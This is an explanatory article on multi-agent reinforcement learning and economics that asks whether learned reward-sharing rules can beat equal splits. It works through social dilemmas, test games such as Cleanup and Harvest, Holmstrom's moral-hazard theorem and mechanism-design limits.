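# Can learned reward-sharing rules replace equal splits among self-interested agents?

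## What a reward-sharing rule is and what replacing equal splits would mean

A reward-sharing rule is a function that divides what a group earns among its members. It takes as input what each member did, what resulted, and how much each contributed, and it outputs each member's reward. The simplest rule gives everyone the same share. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, researchers usually write the rule before training begins. Some have asked whether the programs could learn the rule themselves, and whether programs that each pursue their own reward would do as well under it as under equal shares.

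### Learners, games and dilemmas

A reinforcement learner, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Several such agents in one environment play a Markov game, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions and each agent receives its own reward. A self-interested agent trains on that reward alone. Game theorists often use "self-interested" more loosely. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes that self-interested agents do not necessarily want to harm each other, or even care only about themselves. The narrow sense sets a harder test, because any cooperation must then come from the incentives in the game.

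Independent learners treat one another as part of the environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if such learners settle on deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody, as in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. A player that defects collects 1 for itself, and a player that cooperates gives 3 to the other. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

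Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma by three conditions. Welfare, the sum of all rewards, rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. Each agent can still earn more by defecting, at least against some choices by the others. Every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. An outcome is efficient if it maximises welfare, however the rewards are divided. If a group can earn at most 12, an outcome in which one agent takes all 12 is as efficient as one with even shares.

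A transfer moves reward from one agent to another and leaves the total unchanged. Suppose the two players in the dilemma above pool their rewards and split them equally. A cooperator facing a defector used to get 0 while the defector got 4, and now both get 2. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, so cooperating is now worth 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. The equal split removes the dilemma, which largely explains why it is the usual choice. It also satisfies budget balance, meaning it distributes exactly what the group earned. A bonus from an outside sponsor or a fine that nobody collects would break that condition.

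### Three test games

A two-by-two table leaves out time, space and skill. Most experiments on learned sharing therefore use small video games, and three of them recur.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two of the three: Cleanup, which was new, and Harvest, which was adapted from earlier work. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from a field. Waste slowly builds up in a separate body of water that feeds the field. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so an agent must clean the water before any apples can grow. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if they all do this, no apples grow.

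In Harvest, by contrast, the apples are there at the start, and the agents must hold back from picking too many. An apple grows back faster the more uneaten apples surround it, and a patch picked bare never recovers. The agent that picks an apple gets all of its reward, while the slower regrowth hurts everyone. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained self-interested agents in a version of Harvest, adding players one at a time, and showed that the temptation to overpick grows with the group. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing back in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches early, and everyone ended up with less reward.

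Escape Room is the smallest of the three games. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* to isolate the problem of reward transfer. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents hold a lever, and each agent that pulls the lever loses 1. With two agents, the best joint result is 10 − 1 = 9. If both pull, both lose 1 and nobody leaves, so the game fails the third condition for a social dilemma given above. The efficient outcome leaves one agent worse off than if it had stood still, and without a transfer no self-interested agent has a reason to take that role.

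Different papers set up the same game differently. Hughes and colleagues put five agents in Cleanup, Willis and colleagues put seven, and Yang and colleagues used small maps on which one cleaner and one harvester suffice. Raw scores are therefore comparable only within a paper.

### Dividing twelve

Whether agents accept a rule depends on what they could get without it. An agent's outside option is what it would earn if it refused to cooperate, and the surplus is the group's joint reward minus the sum of the outside options. In an invented example, a harvester earns 7 alone and a cleaner earns 1. Together they earn 12, so the surplus is 12 − (7 + 1) = 4.

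"Equal split" can mean two different things here. Alonso-Meijide, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with a priori unions*, give both formulas. Write v(N) for what the whole group of n agents earns and v(i) for what agent i earns alone. The equal split of the total gives each agent

v(N) / n,

and the equal split of the surplus gives agent i

v(i) + [v(N) − Σ v(j)] / n,

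where the sum runs over all agents. With two agents the second formula coincides with the Shapley value, a division by average marginal contribution, as the results in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) imply. A third way to divide the 12 is to let one agent make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Division | Harvester | Cleaner | Harvester's gain | Cleaner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
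| Each works alone | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split of the total | 6 | 6 | −1 | +5 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 9 | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Harvester makes the offer | about 11 | about 1 | about +4 | about 0 |
| Cleaner makes the offer | about 7 | about 5 | about 0 | about +4 |

Under an equal split of the total, the harvester would lose 1 by joining, so it refuses. The two then work alone, and the group earns 8 instead of 12. The rule looks generous to the cleaner but leaves it with only 1. An equal split of the surplus would give the cleaner 3 and leave both agents better off by 2 than working alone.

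The offers are extreme because the agent receiving one can only compare it with refusal. If the harvester proposes to keep 10.9 and give the cleaner 1.1, the cleaner does better by accepting. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result that, when agents can sign contracts to transfer reward, a single proposer keeps the whole gain and every other agent receives exactly what it would have had after a rejection. Such a division is efficient, and the paper describes it as unproblematic in tasks such as coordinating a fleet of robots but clearly unfair in other settings. Any division that gives the harvester between 7 and 11 meets the participation condition, meaning that no agent ends up below its outside option. All these divisions have the same welfare of 12, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one.

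An equal split also depends on the unit being counted. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues discuss six flats that share the 120,000-euro cost of a lift. Dutch law by default charges each flat 20,000 euros. The Spanish method, applied by floor area, charges the largest flat about 39,000 and each of the smallest about 13,000. Both are equal splits, the first per flat and the second per square metre. In a game with learning agents, the unit is nearly always the agent, whatever its size or workload.

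### Two things called "reward sharing"

The literature uses "reward-sharing rule" for two operations that can look identical in code. Willis and colleagues use "reward shaping" for changing the signal an agent trains on and "reward transfer" for moving a payoff that the agent's owner cares about.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent is an example of shaping. It trains on

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward,

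where α sets how much the partner counts. For transfer, Willis and colleagues use a scheme they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a proportion s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

s × R(i) + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × the sum of the others' rewards.

When s = 1, nobody shares, and when s = 1/n, the total is split equally. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for such experiments, calls these two extremes "individual" and "common" reward. With two agents, the formulas for shaping and transfer are the same if α = 1 − s, so a learning algorithm that receives only the resulting number cannot determine which operation produced it.

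Shaping and transfer differ in the reward each agent ends up with. In Escape Room with two agents and an even weight on both rewards, the agent at the lever trains on (−1 + 10) / 2 = 4.5, so it learns to pull. Under shaping, the 4.5 is only a training signal, and the agent still loses 1 in the game. An owner who wanted it to earn reward would have done better to leave it selfish and standing still. Under transfer, the agent actually receives 4.5 and its partner keeps 4.5 instead of 10, so the lever-puller's owner has a reason to accept the arrangement.

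Only transfer, then, is a test of self-interested agents. Shaping shows what agents do once they have been made to care about each other, but doesn't explain why a self-interested party would build such an agent. The Stag Hunt is a partial exception. In this game, two players do best by hunting together, a lone hunter does worst, and foraging is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making one of the two players more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting, so a selfish owner could profit from an unselfish agent. The result depends on both players agreeing about which equilibrium is better. In Escape Room, the players disagree about who should pull the lever, and an agent that cares about the other only loses reward by it.

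### Who makes the rule

A sharing rule can come from a designer, a planner or the agents themselves. A designer fixes the rule in advance, as with common reward. A planner is outside the group and learns by watching how the group responds. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) compares such a planner with two fixed rules, equal allocation and allocation in proportion to contributions. In that study, equal allocation encouraged free-riding. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the rule comes from the agents. Each agent learns an incentive function, which sets how much reward it gives others for their actions, and adjusts that function to raise its own earnings.

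Real systems mix these origins. In the work of Christoffersen and colleagues, agents can choose or reject a contract, but the researchers defined the possible contracts. In Cleanup, a contract is a single number between 0 and 0.2, the reward transferred for each piece of waste removed. The agents learn that number, but a human decided to reward cleaning. In the reward exchange experiments, agents do transfer reward, but the researchers set s and lower it step by step. How far agents can be said to have "learned to share" depends on how much of the rule they were free to change.

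### Four tests for a replacement

The group's **welfare**, meaning its total reward, should be at least as high as it would be under an equal split. The usual comparisons don't test this. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues and Christoffersen and colleagues both compared their methods with agents that share nothing and with a central controller trained on the group's total reward. Neither comparison involves separate learners under an equal split, which are much harder to beat than agents that share nothing.

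A high total can hide a very uneven division, and researchers have measured the two separately for years. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) scored groups on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives a more recent example. Its most productive group in five-agent Cleanup collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, designed to be averse to inequality, collected about 12% fewer apples, and each agent took roughly a fifth of the apples and a fifth of the work. The first group scored 70 and the second 270 on Nash welfare, which is in essence the geometric mean of the agents' returns and drops towards zero when anyone is left with nothing. These results show that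 the total alone is a poor guide, but because both groups used shaping, they don't show what self-interested agents would accept.

Fairness can also be measured in more than one way. For the harvester and the cleaner, a division of 6 and 6 equalises the totals, while 9 and 3 equalises the gains. The geometric mean of the two payoffs is 6 for 6 and 6, about 5.2 for 9 and 3, and about 3.3 for 11 and 1, so the division that scores highest on this measure is 6 and 6, which the harvester would refuse. A result on fairness means little without a statement of which equality it refers to.

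The participation condition is that no agent should end up below its outside option. In simulation, the natural estimate of that option is what the same agents earn when they train separately with no sharing. In the standard games this is often close to zero. For example, selfish learners earn 0 in Mohamed and colleagues' Escape Room. Almost any division of a positive total, including an equal one, then meets the condition. The condition matters mainly when outside options differ between agents, as they do for the harvester, and they seldom differ in symmetric games.

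**Robustness to new partners.** Agents that train together can adapt to each other so closely that they fail to cooperate with anyone else. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) tests for this risk with a suite of more than 250 scenarios. A population first trains freely in an environment. Its members are then mixed with unfamiliar agents, and their average return is measured without further learning. The unfamiliar agents are a minority in some scenarios and the majority in others. The paper also suggests recording how the unfamiliar agents fare, which matters here because a learned sharing rule might keep its own group's returns high by giving unfamiliar agents too little reward. An equal split has the advantage of needing no knowledge of the partner, but the policies agents learn under it can still fail with new partners. A fair comparison would therefore test groups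 trained under each rule with the same unfamiliar agents.

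## Equal splits: what they achieve and where they fail

The equal split removed the two-player dilemma described earlier because the players pooled everything, including their losses from cooperating. Many groups can pool only what they produce. Suppose four agents each decide whether to work. An agent that works adds b = 3 to a pool that all n = 4 agents share equally, but it alone gives up c = 1 in time or electricity. Its share of that 3 is b/n = 0.75, so it loses 0.25 by working, whatever the others do. Nobody works, although each agent would end up with 12/4 − 1 = 2 if they all did.

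In general, an agent works only if b/n exceeds c, while the group gains from that agent's work whenever b exceeds c. The gap between the two conditions widens as the group grows. With these numbers, both members of a pair would work, since each gets back 1.5 from its own work. Members of a trio would be indifferent, and in any larger group nobody would work.

The result changes if the four agents pool their costs as well. Working then adds 3 to the pool and takes 1 out, which raises every agent's reward by (b − c)/n = 0.5, so everyone works. When all four work, each gets 2 whether or not they pool costs. A lone shirker gets 9/4 = 2.25 if costs are private, but (9 − 3)/4 = 1.5 if the group pools them.

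Much of the disagreement about equal sharing comes from this difference. Economists who study teams usually treat effort as a private cost and conclude that equal sharing encourages free-riding. Equal allocation also encouraged free-riding in the network resource study mentioned above. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually add up the agents' complete rewards, costs included, and find that a common reward aligns the agents' interests. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that cleans gives up apples it could have picked, and a common reward automatically counts those lost apples.

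A designer who can measure costs can also pool them on purpose. *s³* (2026) describes a method for training teams of language models in which every agent receives the same reward:

S × (1 − 0.25 × the fraction of the team's token allowance that it spent),

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tokens are the units of text that the models generate. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, so one agent's needless messages lower everybody's reward. A failing team pays no token cost, because such a charge would reward it for giving up early. The scheme works because one developer runs all the agents and can count their tokens. If the agents had separate owners, each owner would have a reason to overstate its costs, and the group would need the kind of monitoring that an equal split normally avoids.

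### Why no division of output is fully efficient

If equal shares of output fail to motivate the four agents, unequal shares might seem worth trying. The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that for a broad class of teams no division of output produces efficient effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in the original proof, gives the assumptions:

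- The team has at least two members. Each chooses how much effort to make, on a continuous scale, and the others can observe only the team's total output.
- Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns.
- Each member cares about its pay minus its own cost of effort, and that cost rises smoothly, at a constant or increasing rate.
- The efficient outcome requires some effort from everyone and yields a positive surplus.
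- The rule satisfies budget balance at every level of output.

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the efficient effort levels a Nash equilibrium. This holds even for rules that are unequal, jump at certain levels of output, or fine some members.

The proof starts at the efficient point, where the last bit of each member's effort costs as much as it adds to output. A member who slacks off slightly, reducing output by ε, therefore saves about ε. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least ε. Since nobody knows who slacked off, the rule has to cut the pay of all n members by that much, or n × ε in total. But budget balance allows total pay to fall only by ε, the output lost.

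The theorem doesn't cover the four-agent example because the agents there can only work or not work, but the same arithmetic applies. If one agent shirks, output falls from 12 to 9. To keep all four working, the rule would have to cut each agent's pay by at least 1 after such a fall, or 4 in total, but output falls by only 3. So no division of the output, equal or unequal, gets all four to work.

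The theorem covers every function from total output to shares, so it applies to learned rules as well as fixed ones. A neural network that takes in the output and returns the shares is one such function, however it was trained. Better training can find the best of these functions, but where the theorem applies, none of them is efficient.

An invented example gives a sense of the loss. Let each unit of effort add b to output, and let an effort of e cost e²/2. The efficient effort is then b, but an agent that receives a fraction α of output chooses only α × b. Under an equal split, the group achieves (2n − 1)/n² of the greatest possible surplus, which is 75% for two agents, 44% for four and 19% for ten. Even so, the equal split is the best rule of its kind here. If each agent receives a fixed fraction of output, the total surplus is

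b² × (1 − half the sum of the squared fractions),

and this is largest when all the fractions are equal. Learning the fractions helps only if the agents differ. If one of two agents is twice as productive as the other, for instance, the best fractions are 80% and 20%.

### Ways around the theorem

A group can escape Holmstrom's result by relaxing one of its assumptions, the first of which is budget balance. Border gives the example of a rule that pays each member a fixed sum, larger than its cost of effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The four agents could each receive 2.5 if output reaches 12 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that expects the others to work then gains 1.5 by working and 0 by shirking. Someone outside the team has to take the remaining 2, or the whole output if it falls short. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, the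 party that employs the team. He suggested that it gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything to their members.

The rule has two weaknesses in this example. If an agent expects the others to shirk, it has no reason to work, so everyone shirking is also an equilibrium. If output comes to 9, all four agents would rather divide the 9 than give it up, so they need some way to stop themselves from renegotiating.

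Budget balance can also survive if the rule has better information. *Joint Production in Teams* considers teams whose members make several kinds of effort and whose output has several measurable dimensions. It shows that an efficient, budget-balanced rule generically exists, meaning in all but special cases, if and only if

(the number of kinds of effort, added up over all members) / (n − 1) < the number of output measures.

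For four agents with one kind of effort each, the left side is 4/3, so one measure of output is too few, as in Holmstrom's theorem, and two are enough.

Legros and Matthews (1993) found that partnerships whose members choose from a finite set of actions can generically be efficient. The four-agent example is an exception because every agent contributes exactly 3. If the contributions were 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the size of the shortfall would identify a lone shirker, and the rule could give that agent's share to the others. They also showed that many partnerships with smooth effort can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally takes an inefficient action. How close depends on how large a penalty the partners can bear. Agents in grid games have finite sets of actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out an efficient rule for them. But shirkers would have to be identified from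 the total, and when apples grow at random, small differences in the total reveal little about who shirked.

Rasmusen (1987) identified a further exception for members who dislike risk, but it is of little use here because standard reinforcement learners maximise expected reward and are neutral towards risk. Most learned methods, including those of Yang and colleagues and of Christoffersen and colleagues, avoid the problem more simply by letting the rule depend on what each agent did. Such rules can do better than an equal split because they use more information, so a fair comparison should include a hand-written rule with the same information.

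### How much sharing is enough

When agents can pool their entire rewards, an equal split shares more than cooperation requires. Under the reward exchange scheme defined earlier, each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game's symmetrical self-interest level, s*, as the largest s at which cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do.

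In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where payoffs are years in prison, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player cooperates, it gets −3 and the defector gets 0. When the players share rewards, each ends up with s times its own payoff plus (1 − s) times the other's, where s is the fraction of its own payoff that each player keeps.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields s × 0 + (1 − s) × (−3) = −3(1 − s). Cooperating is better when −1 > −3(1 − s), that is, when s < 2/3.

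If the other player defects, cooperating yields s × (−3) + (1 − s) × 0 = −3s and defecting yields −2. Cooperating is better when −3s > −2, which again means s < 2/3.

So s* = 2/3. At that value the players are indifferent, and if they keep any less, both prefer to cooperate. They need to hand over only a little more than a third of their rewards, whereas an equal split would take half.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose an agent gains g by defecting and thereby costs the others h between them. After the exchange it keeps s × g of the gain and bears (1 − s)/(n − 1) × h of the harm, so it prefers to cooperate when

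s < h / [h + (n − 1) × g].

With g = 1 and h = 3, the limit is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/4 for ten. The limit stays above 1/n as long as defection harms the others more than it benefits the defector, so an equal split of complete rewards always resolves this kind of dilemma.

Sharing equally with everyone can also transfer more reward than necessary when agents affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each cooperator gives 3 to the next player in a ring. If all three share uniformly, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If each instead sends a quarter of its reward to the one player who can help it, each can keep 3/4. A rule that reflects who affects whom therefore needs smaller transfers, and learning is a natural way to find one. Both uniform and targeted sharing need a currency that all the agents value equally and a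 way to hold them to the agreement.

In 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated s* for three games from the Melting Pot suite, where no simple formula is available. They first trained agents that kept all of their own reward, then lowered s in steps while the same agents continued learning. This made the test demanding, since the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s, based on five training runs.

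| Game | Agents | Fraction kept under an equal split | Estimated s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | 0.20 | none, as the game is not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, the suite's version of Harvest, the average total rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their own reward to 540 when they kept 0.29. At 0.29, an agent in a group of seven still values an apple it picks 2.5 times as much as an apple picked by another agent. In Clean Up, the total rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. In a recorded run, one agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and getting all its reward from its share of the other agents' rewards.

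Total reward fell slightly as agents shared more in Externality Mushrooms. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward split among everyone. The game only looks like a dilemma, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating green ones. The agents learned to do this only when the researchers added players gradually. Selfish agents can therefore do poorly because they fail to learn what is in their own interest, in which case a new sharing rule may be the wrong remedy.

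Willis and colleagues also trained new groups that had no selfish habits to unlearn. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, groups at s* earned more than groups under an equal split. The evidence for that advantage is modest, because there were only five runs and the stepwise experiment showed no statistically significant difference between s* and fuller sharing. The researchers attribute the advantage to agents learning more easily when their actions have a larger effect on their own reward.

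### Shared reward as a learning signal

An agent can have the right incentive and still fail to notice it. In the earlier example with pooled costs, working raises each agent's reward by 2/n in a group of n. If each agent works at random half the time while learning, the choices of the other n − 1 agents make its reward vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/n. The effect of its own choice, divided by this noise, is 2/√(n − 1), or about 1.2 in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of 101. The number of trials needed to detect the effect is roughly proportional to the number of teammates. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem, and an agent that learns to do nothing while its teammates earn its reward is a "lazy" agent.

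Experiments with drones fit this account. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compared drones that each earned reward for their own actions with drones that shared one reward. The individually rewarded drones learned faster and performed better. The gap became more apparent in larger systems and was smaller where rewards were easy to obtain. Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, found that groups in Cleanup that tuned their own shares earned 34.2% more than groups with fully shared reward.

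One remedy is to estimate each agent's contribution. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) tested three ways of dividing credit in teams of language models: plain averaging, an approximation of the Shapley value, and "difference rewards". A difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had with that agent neutralised. Difference rewards did better on the stricter performance measures, which the paper attributes to less "free-riding noise". The study is evidence for dividing credit more precisely among agents, but it did not test learned rules, because a designer wrote all three formulas in advance.

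Other experiments found that shared reward worked well. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained one, two or three simulated predators to chase a single prey. In one condition only the predator that made the catch earned a reward, and in the other every predator did. Each predator learned independently. When the predators could accelerate at least as fast as the prey, even a lone predator nearly always succeeded, so cooperation could help little. When they had only 80% of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded and the reward rule mattered. Two individually rewarded predators both ran after the prey, but under shared reward one chased while the other took a different route to block the escape. Every group except the individually rewarded pairs succeeded far more often than independent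 predators would be expected to.

Individual reward gave each drone a clear signal because a drone's own actions were a good guide to its usefulness. Among the predators, a blocker may never touch the prey, so a rule that rewards only catches gives it nothing. Individual reward can therefore encourage the wrong behaviour, even though it is a clearer signal.

A large experiment with language models also suggests that enough training can overcome the noise. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists. Every agent learned from one collective reward, with no estimate of who had contributed what. After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. However, all the agents shared one set of weights, so anything one agent learned changed all of them, and none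 had an interest of its own. The experiment shows that a common reward can train a team, but not how separate, self-interested learners would do under the same rule.

### The case for equal splits

An equal split requires only two numbers, the total and the number of members. Difference rewards require an estimate of how the team would have done without each agent. An exact Shapley value requires the worth of every possible subgroup, and a team of ten has 1,023 of them. Poor estimates can cause a rule that relies on them to reward the wrong agents, but they don't affect an equal split.

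An equal split is also hard to game. If rewards depend on measured contributions, agents gain by raising the measurement, whether or not the group benefits. An agent rewarded for each piece of waste it removes, for example, would gain from having more waste to remove. Under an equal split, an agent gains nothing by taking credit for a teammate's work. But an owner can gain by adding an idle copy of its agent to the group. If four agents share 12, each gets 3. With the copy there are five shares of 2.4, and the owner collects two of them, or 4.8. An equal split among programs therefore needs a reliable way to establish who counts as a member.

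Requiring equal pay can cost an employer little. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur et al., 2026) studies an employer that chooses which agents to hire for a project and promises each a fraction of the reward if the project succeeds. Without restrictions, the employer can pay each agent just enough to motivate it to work. Under equal pay, it must pay every hired agent as much as the one who needs the most. In the worst case, the ratio of unrestricted profit to equal-pay profit grows in proportion to log n / log log n, where n is the number of agents. That expression is about 3 for a hundred agents and only about 5 for a million. The bound holds for a wide class of projects, including those in which each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. For a still wider class, the worst-case ratio grows at least as fast as √n.

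In the simple additive case, the best equal-pay contract is also easy to compute, while finding the best unrestricted contract is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Equal pay has no such computational advantage for the more complex projects that Feldman and colleagues studied. In their model, the employer keeps part of the reward and can leave agents out, so the results concern equal pay among those hired and do not extend directly to a group that must divide the whole reward among all its members.

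Finally, equal shares are easy to agree on because nobody has to argue about the value of their own work, and bargainers often settle on them by convention. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) gives the example of Suma Wholefoods, a British wholesaler that pays its workers equally because it sees each as a co-owner whose contribution the business needs. The paper associates equal pay with strong cohesion but notes that it isn't viable everywhere. A worker who could earn much more elsewhere is in the same position as the harvester who is offered 6 but can earn 7 alone.

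## Rules set by a designer or learned by an outside planner

A designer who knew that the harvester could earn 7 alone would offer it more than 7, and the two agents would cooperate. In this approach, which economists call mechanism design, the designer picks a goal, such as the highest total reward, works out how self-interested agents would behave under each possible rule, and commits to the rule with the best predicted outcome. The agents do not help choose the rule, although they may be free to refuse it.

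The standard formulation goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), participants send messages, such as bids, votes or statements of their costs, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible combination of messages. An equal split of the total requires no messages, while an equal split of the surplus requires knowing each agent's outside option.

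Committing to a rule makes the designer's promises credible. Suppose a designer promises the cleaner a reward of 3 for clearing the waste. Once the water is clean, a designer who could still change the rule might give the cleaner nothing, and a cleaner that expected this would never start. Commitment also keeps the reward for each outcome the same while agents learn, though they still have to adapt to each other. If the rule changes during training, an agent's past experience can mislead it.

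The designer needs to know enough about the game to predict behaviour and choose a good rule, and needs the power to collect and redistribute rewards to carry it out. A researcher who wrote the simulation has both, but someone setting rules for agents with different owners may have neither. Designers also have their own interests, and the academy's shorter account, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), warns that people with the power to choose a rule will not necessarily choose an efficient one.

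### Private information

An equal split of the surplus works only if the agents report their outside options truthfully. When the harvester reports h and the cleaner reports c, the harvester receives

6 + (h − c)/2,

and the cleaner gets the rest of the 12. Truthful reports of 7 and 1 give the division of 9 and 3. But each agent gains 0.5 for every unit by which it exaggerates. If the harvester claims 9, it receives 10. If the cleaner claims 4 at the same time, the claims add up to 13, the rule finds no surplus to divide, and the agents work alone for a total of 8. Rules that reimburse costs or reward contributions have the same weakness whenever the agents know these amounts and the designer doesn't.

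Learning the rule doesn't remove the problem, because of the revelation principle. For any rule, however complicated, and any equilibrium the agents reach under it, there is another rule that produces the same outcome by asking the agents directly for their private information, and makes truthful answers optimal. To construct it, the designer works out from each agent's answer what message an agent with that information would have sent under the original rule, then applies the original rule to those messages. If an agent could gain by misreporting under the new rule, it could also have gained by sending a different message under the original one, so the agents would not have been in equilibrium.

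Any limit on truthful rules is therefore a limit on all rules, including a neural network trained on millions of games. The principle also covers hidden actions and rules with several stages, but it applies only to equilibria. Agents partway through training may report truthfully because they haven't yet discovered that exaggerating would increase their reward, so a rule can look better early in training than it will later.

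### Truthful reports and the budget

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that make truthful reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Suppose three agents are considering a shared sensor that costs 9 and is worth 5, 4 and 3 to them. Each reports a value, and the group buys the sensor if the reports add up to more than 9. In the simplest version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each agent then pays the cost minus the sum of the others' reports:

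| Agent | Value | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 − (4 + 3) = 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 − (5 + 3) = 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 − (5 + 4) = 0 | 3 |

An agent's report affects whether the group buys the sensor, but not what the agent pays if the group buys it. The agent's gain from a purchase is its true value plus the others' reports minus the cost. When the others are truthful, this gain equals the whole group's surplus, here 12 − 9 = 3. The agent therefore wants the purchase exactly when a truthful report would lead to it.

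The three payments cover only 3 of the 9, so someone outside the group must supply the other 6. Giving every agent the whole surplus requires three times the surplus, much as, under Holmstrom's theorem, every member of a team would have to bear the full loss from shirking. Other versions of the mechanism can collect too much. Returning the excess to the agents would remove their reason to be truthful, and throwing it away would waste reward. The mechanism therefore does not satisfy budget balance in general.

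Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance if truthfulness only has to be best on average, given what each agent believes about the others. Their mechanism is fully efficient, but participation must be compulsory because some agents that know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when participation is voluntary and the decision to fund a joint project must be unanimous, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make them all better off.

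Historically, French villages required unanimity for projects such as draining marshland. English villages did not, and they decided on such projects much earlier.

### The limit for two parties

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the best-known result of this kind. A seller owns one object that a buyer might want. The theorem assumes that:

- Each party knows its own value for the object but not the other's, and the two values are statistically independent.
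- Each value can lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties are neutral towards risk.
- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these assumptions, no rule leads to trade in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

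The harvester and the cleaner fit this model if both know that they can earn 12 together but each keeps its outside option private. The harvester in effect sells its participation to the cleaner and gives up the 7 it could earn alone. That participation is worth 11 to the cleaner, which could earn only 1 alone. If each is unsure enough about the other's outside option that the possible ranges of these two amounts overlap, every voluntary rule that balances the budget will sometimes leave them working apart when they would earn more together.

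Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the size of the loss for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this case, the best rule that a person could write or a network could learn is for both parties to name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In the relevant equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still achieve 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

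Even the best rule doesn't guarantee this result. The academy notes that the split-the-difference game has infinitely many other equilibria, and that the parties never trade in the worst of them. Learning agents could settle into one of these other equilibria. Economists following Eric Maskin have therefore looked for rules whose equilibria are all good, and found a modified version of this game with that property.

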